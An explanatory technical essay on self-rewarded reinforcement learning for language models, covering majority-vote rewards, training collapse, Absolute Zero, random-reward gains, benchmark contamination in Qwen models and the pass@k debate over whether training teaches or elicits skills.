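In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the policy answers a question many times and the most common answer becomes the label, so there is no separate judge. Every response that gives this answer earns a reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2% when the model trained on the test questions without their answers.

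A majority vote is a sensible use of computing power when wrong answers are scattered. If a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly win a vote among 64 attempts. Training then teaches the policy to give the winning answer on its first attempt.

Huang, Block, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In their basic version, a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gave it, and training concentrates the policy on the most probable responses. This saves the computation of searching for the best response each time someone asks a question, but it creates no new information about the task.

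The same process reinforces a wrong answer if it is the most common one. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, and out of ten attempts, four give 12, three give 15 and the other three give different wrong answers. The majority label is 12. GRPO gives each response ending in 12 an advantage of +1.22 and every other response −0.82, so the correct responses get the same penalty as the other wrong ones. The table shows what happens if each round of training triples the odds of answering 12 and lowers the probabilities of all the other answers in proportion.

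| Round | Answers 12 (wrong) | Answers 15 (right) | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 3% |

Counting more votes doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes 12 more certain to win. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.95, which looks like progress.

Wrong majorities are common on hard problems. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 73% of the 2024 AIME. Zuo and colleagues found that only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong majority still correctly gets a 0. The rewards are less useful than the 92% suggests, because when the majority is wrong, only wrong responses earn a reward, and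 the correctly assigned zeros don't help the policy tell the right answer from the rest.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested the effect of incorrect labels by rewarding a model for matching its own wrong answers. Compared with training on correct labels, its average reward was 149% higher, because it already favoured the rewarded answers, but its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower.

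#### When self-rewarded training collapses

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examined rewards based on majority votes and on the model's confidence. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, all such rewards eventually made the policy collapse on large training sets, within about 1,000 updates even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates, while the average reward kept rising. Small datasets prevented collapse, which may be why TTRL does well on a few dozen test questions. The paper also found that the point at which a model collapses predicts how much it will gain from reinforcement learning in general.

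Majority-vote training can make a model lose abilities without lowering its average accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' study of three models, average accuracy stayed flat or rose during this training, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%.

A little outside information can help a lot. JURY-RL takes a vote among the policy's answers, but accepts the winning answer only if Lean can verify a proof of it. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers. In another study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

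#### Self-set tasks with an outside check

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao, Yiran Wu and colleagues described in 2025, also uses no human labels or problem sets, but its rewards come from a Python interpreter. A language model invents small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Given a program, it may have to predict the output for a particular input, or find an input that produces a particular output. The interpreter runs the code to check each solution.

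The model also receives a reward for inventing useful tasks. If it solves a task a fraction s of the time, the reward is 1 − s, or 0 if the task is impossible. A task it solves one time in four therefore gives a reward of 0.75, and one it always solves gives 0. This favours hard but solvable tasks, much as self-play gives a chess program an opponent of about its own strength.

The researchers reported better average results on maths and coding than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. "Zero data" describes only this stage, since the models had already been pretrained. The interpreter is also an external source of training signal. If it treated every plus sign as a minus sign, the model would learn to predict the outputs of that altered language, even if its own majority vote strongly favoured the usual ones.

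### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how poor a reward could be before training stopped working. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
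| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. But rewards unrelated to correctness almost never helped Llama or OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. TTRL also improved Qwen models but often failed to improve the others. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models, every reward except the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

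#### A habit that was already there

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Without any training, beginning every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

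Switching to code can't easily explain the whole gain. If the model had used code every time and kept its 60.9% accuracy with code, it would have gained 11.5 points, about half of what the random rewards produced. When the model was trained with correct answers instead, its use of code rose at first but then fell as it got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it was learning more than the habit of using code.

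Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards could strengthen a habit because of clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO uses each batch of answers for several updates, and clipping typically stops an update from pushing a token's probability above 1.2 times or below 0.8 times its earlier value. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit matters. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping stops some of the downward pushes, so tokens that were already likely become more likely.

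The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Without clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with some random seeds and got worse with others. Peter Chen and colleagues calculated that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

#### Memorised tests and weak baselines

Mingqi Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that incorrect rewards improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama or OLMo, although Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorisation than Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

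Qwen's starting score was also unusually low. *Spurious Rewards* reports that replacing the model's default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised its score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before claiming training has improved a model's reasoning, researchers should at least show that the trained model beats the original given a few worked examples in its prompt, a baseline that requires no training.

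In the February 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Contamination seriously weakens the Qwen results and casts doubt on TTRL's 40.2%, because there are signs that the same model was trained on the 2024 AIME.

#### Gains on problems that nobody had published

Memorised tests can't be the whole explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also proved that a random reward R carries no information about whether an answer is correct (C), given the question X and the training history H:

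I(R; C | H, X) = 0

Replacing the answer key would not change any update, so any improvement has to come from the starting model, the prompts and the training procedure.

OLMo's developers published copies of the model from many points in its pretraining, so the researchers could find out when random rewards begin to work. An early copy gained almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. A copy from the end of the main pretraining stage, which scored 2.5%, gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. A slightly later copy had also had some training on more selective data that included maths, and random rewards raised its average score from 13.5% to 40.3%.

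The effect varies widely. Half of the eight runs behind that last figure produced almost all of the gain, and across twelve copies from the later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Some of the averages may be positive only because a model that starts at 13.5% can rise much further than it can fall.

Picking the best run by its test score also reintroduces outside information. Choosing one of 16 runs this way can supply up to 4 bits about the correct answers, even if the rewards supplied none. In one experiment, the best of 16 runs reached 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

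In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, some runs improved greatly, and the best rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Since there was no problem to solve, training must have brought out some general way of answering maths questions, such as reasoning in steps or giving the answer in the expected form.

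### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

Correct rewards might also mostly bring out what a model can already do. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

They found that models trained on verifiable rewards did better than their base models at k = 1, but worse at large values such as k = 256. Both results can hold at once. In this made-up example, training makes one problem much easier and the other impossible:

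| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) disputes this conclusion. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty to limit its drift from a reference model, which they regularly reset. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it got. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the largest gains came where the base model had struggled most. It also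 finds that several well-known gains from such training shrink or disappear when the base model gets the same prompts and number of attempts.

High values of k can make the base model look better than it is. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so guessing at random 256 times finds the right one about 23% of the time. Tu and colleagues note that requiring valid reasoning as well as the right answer often makes the gain from training look larger.

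The dispute also depends on what counts as something a model "can already do". A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a literal sense no training adds a solution that wasn't there before. It makes more sense to ask how much selection a solution needs. Selecting something the base model does once in 256 attempts takes 8 bits of information, and selecting something it does once in a billion takes about 30. "Bringing out" is a fair description of the first case, but "teaching" fits the second better because the model would practically never produce the solution by itself, even though pretraining supplied the ingredients.

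Random rewards carry no information about which attempts are correct, so they can only strengthen behaviors the policy already produces fairly often. Correct rewards can carry that information, but a policy that succeeds once in a billion attempts will hardly ever receive a reward. It needs easier problems first, or partial successes that make the next step more likely. This may be why long training runs give different results from shorter ones.
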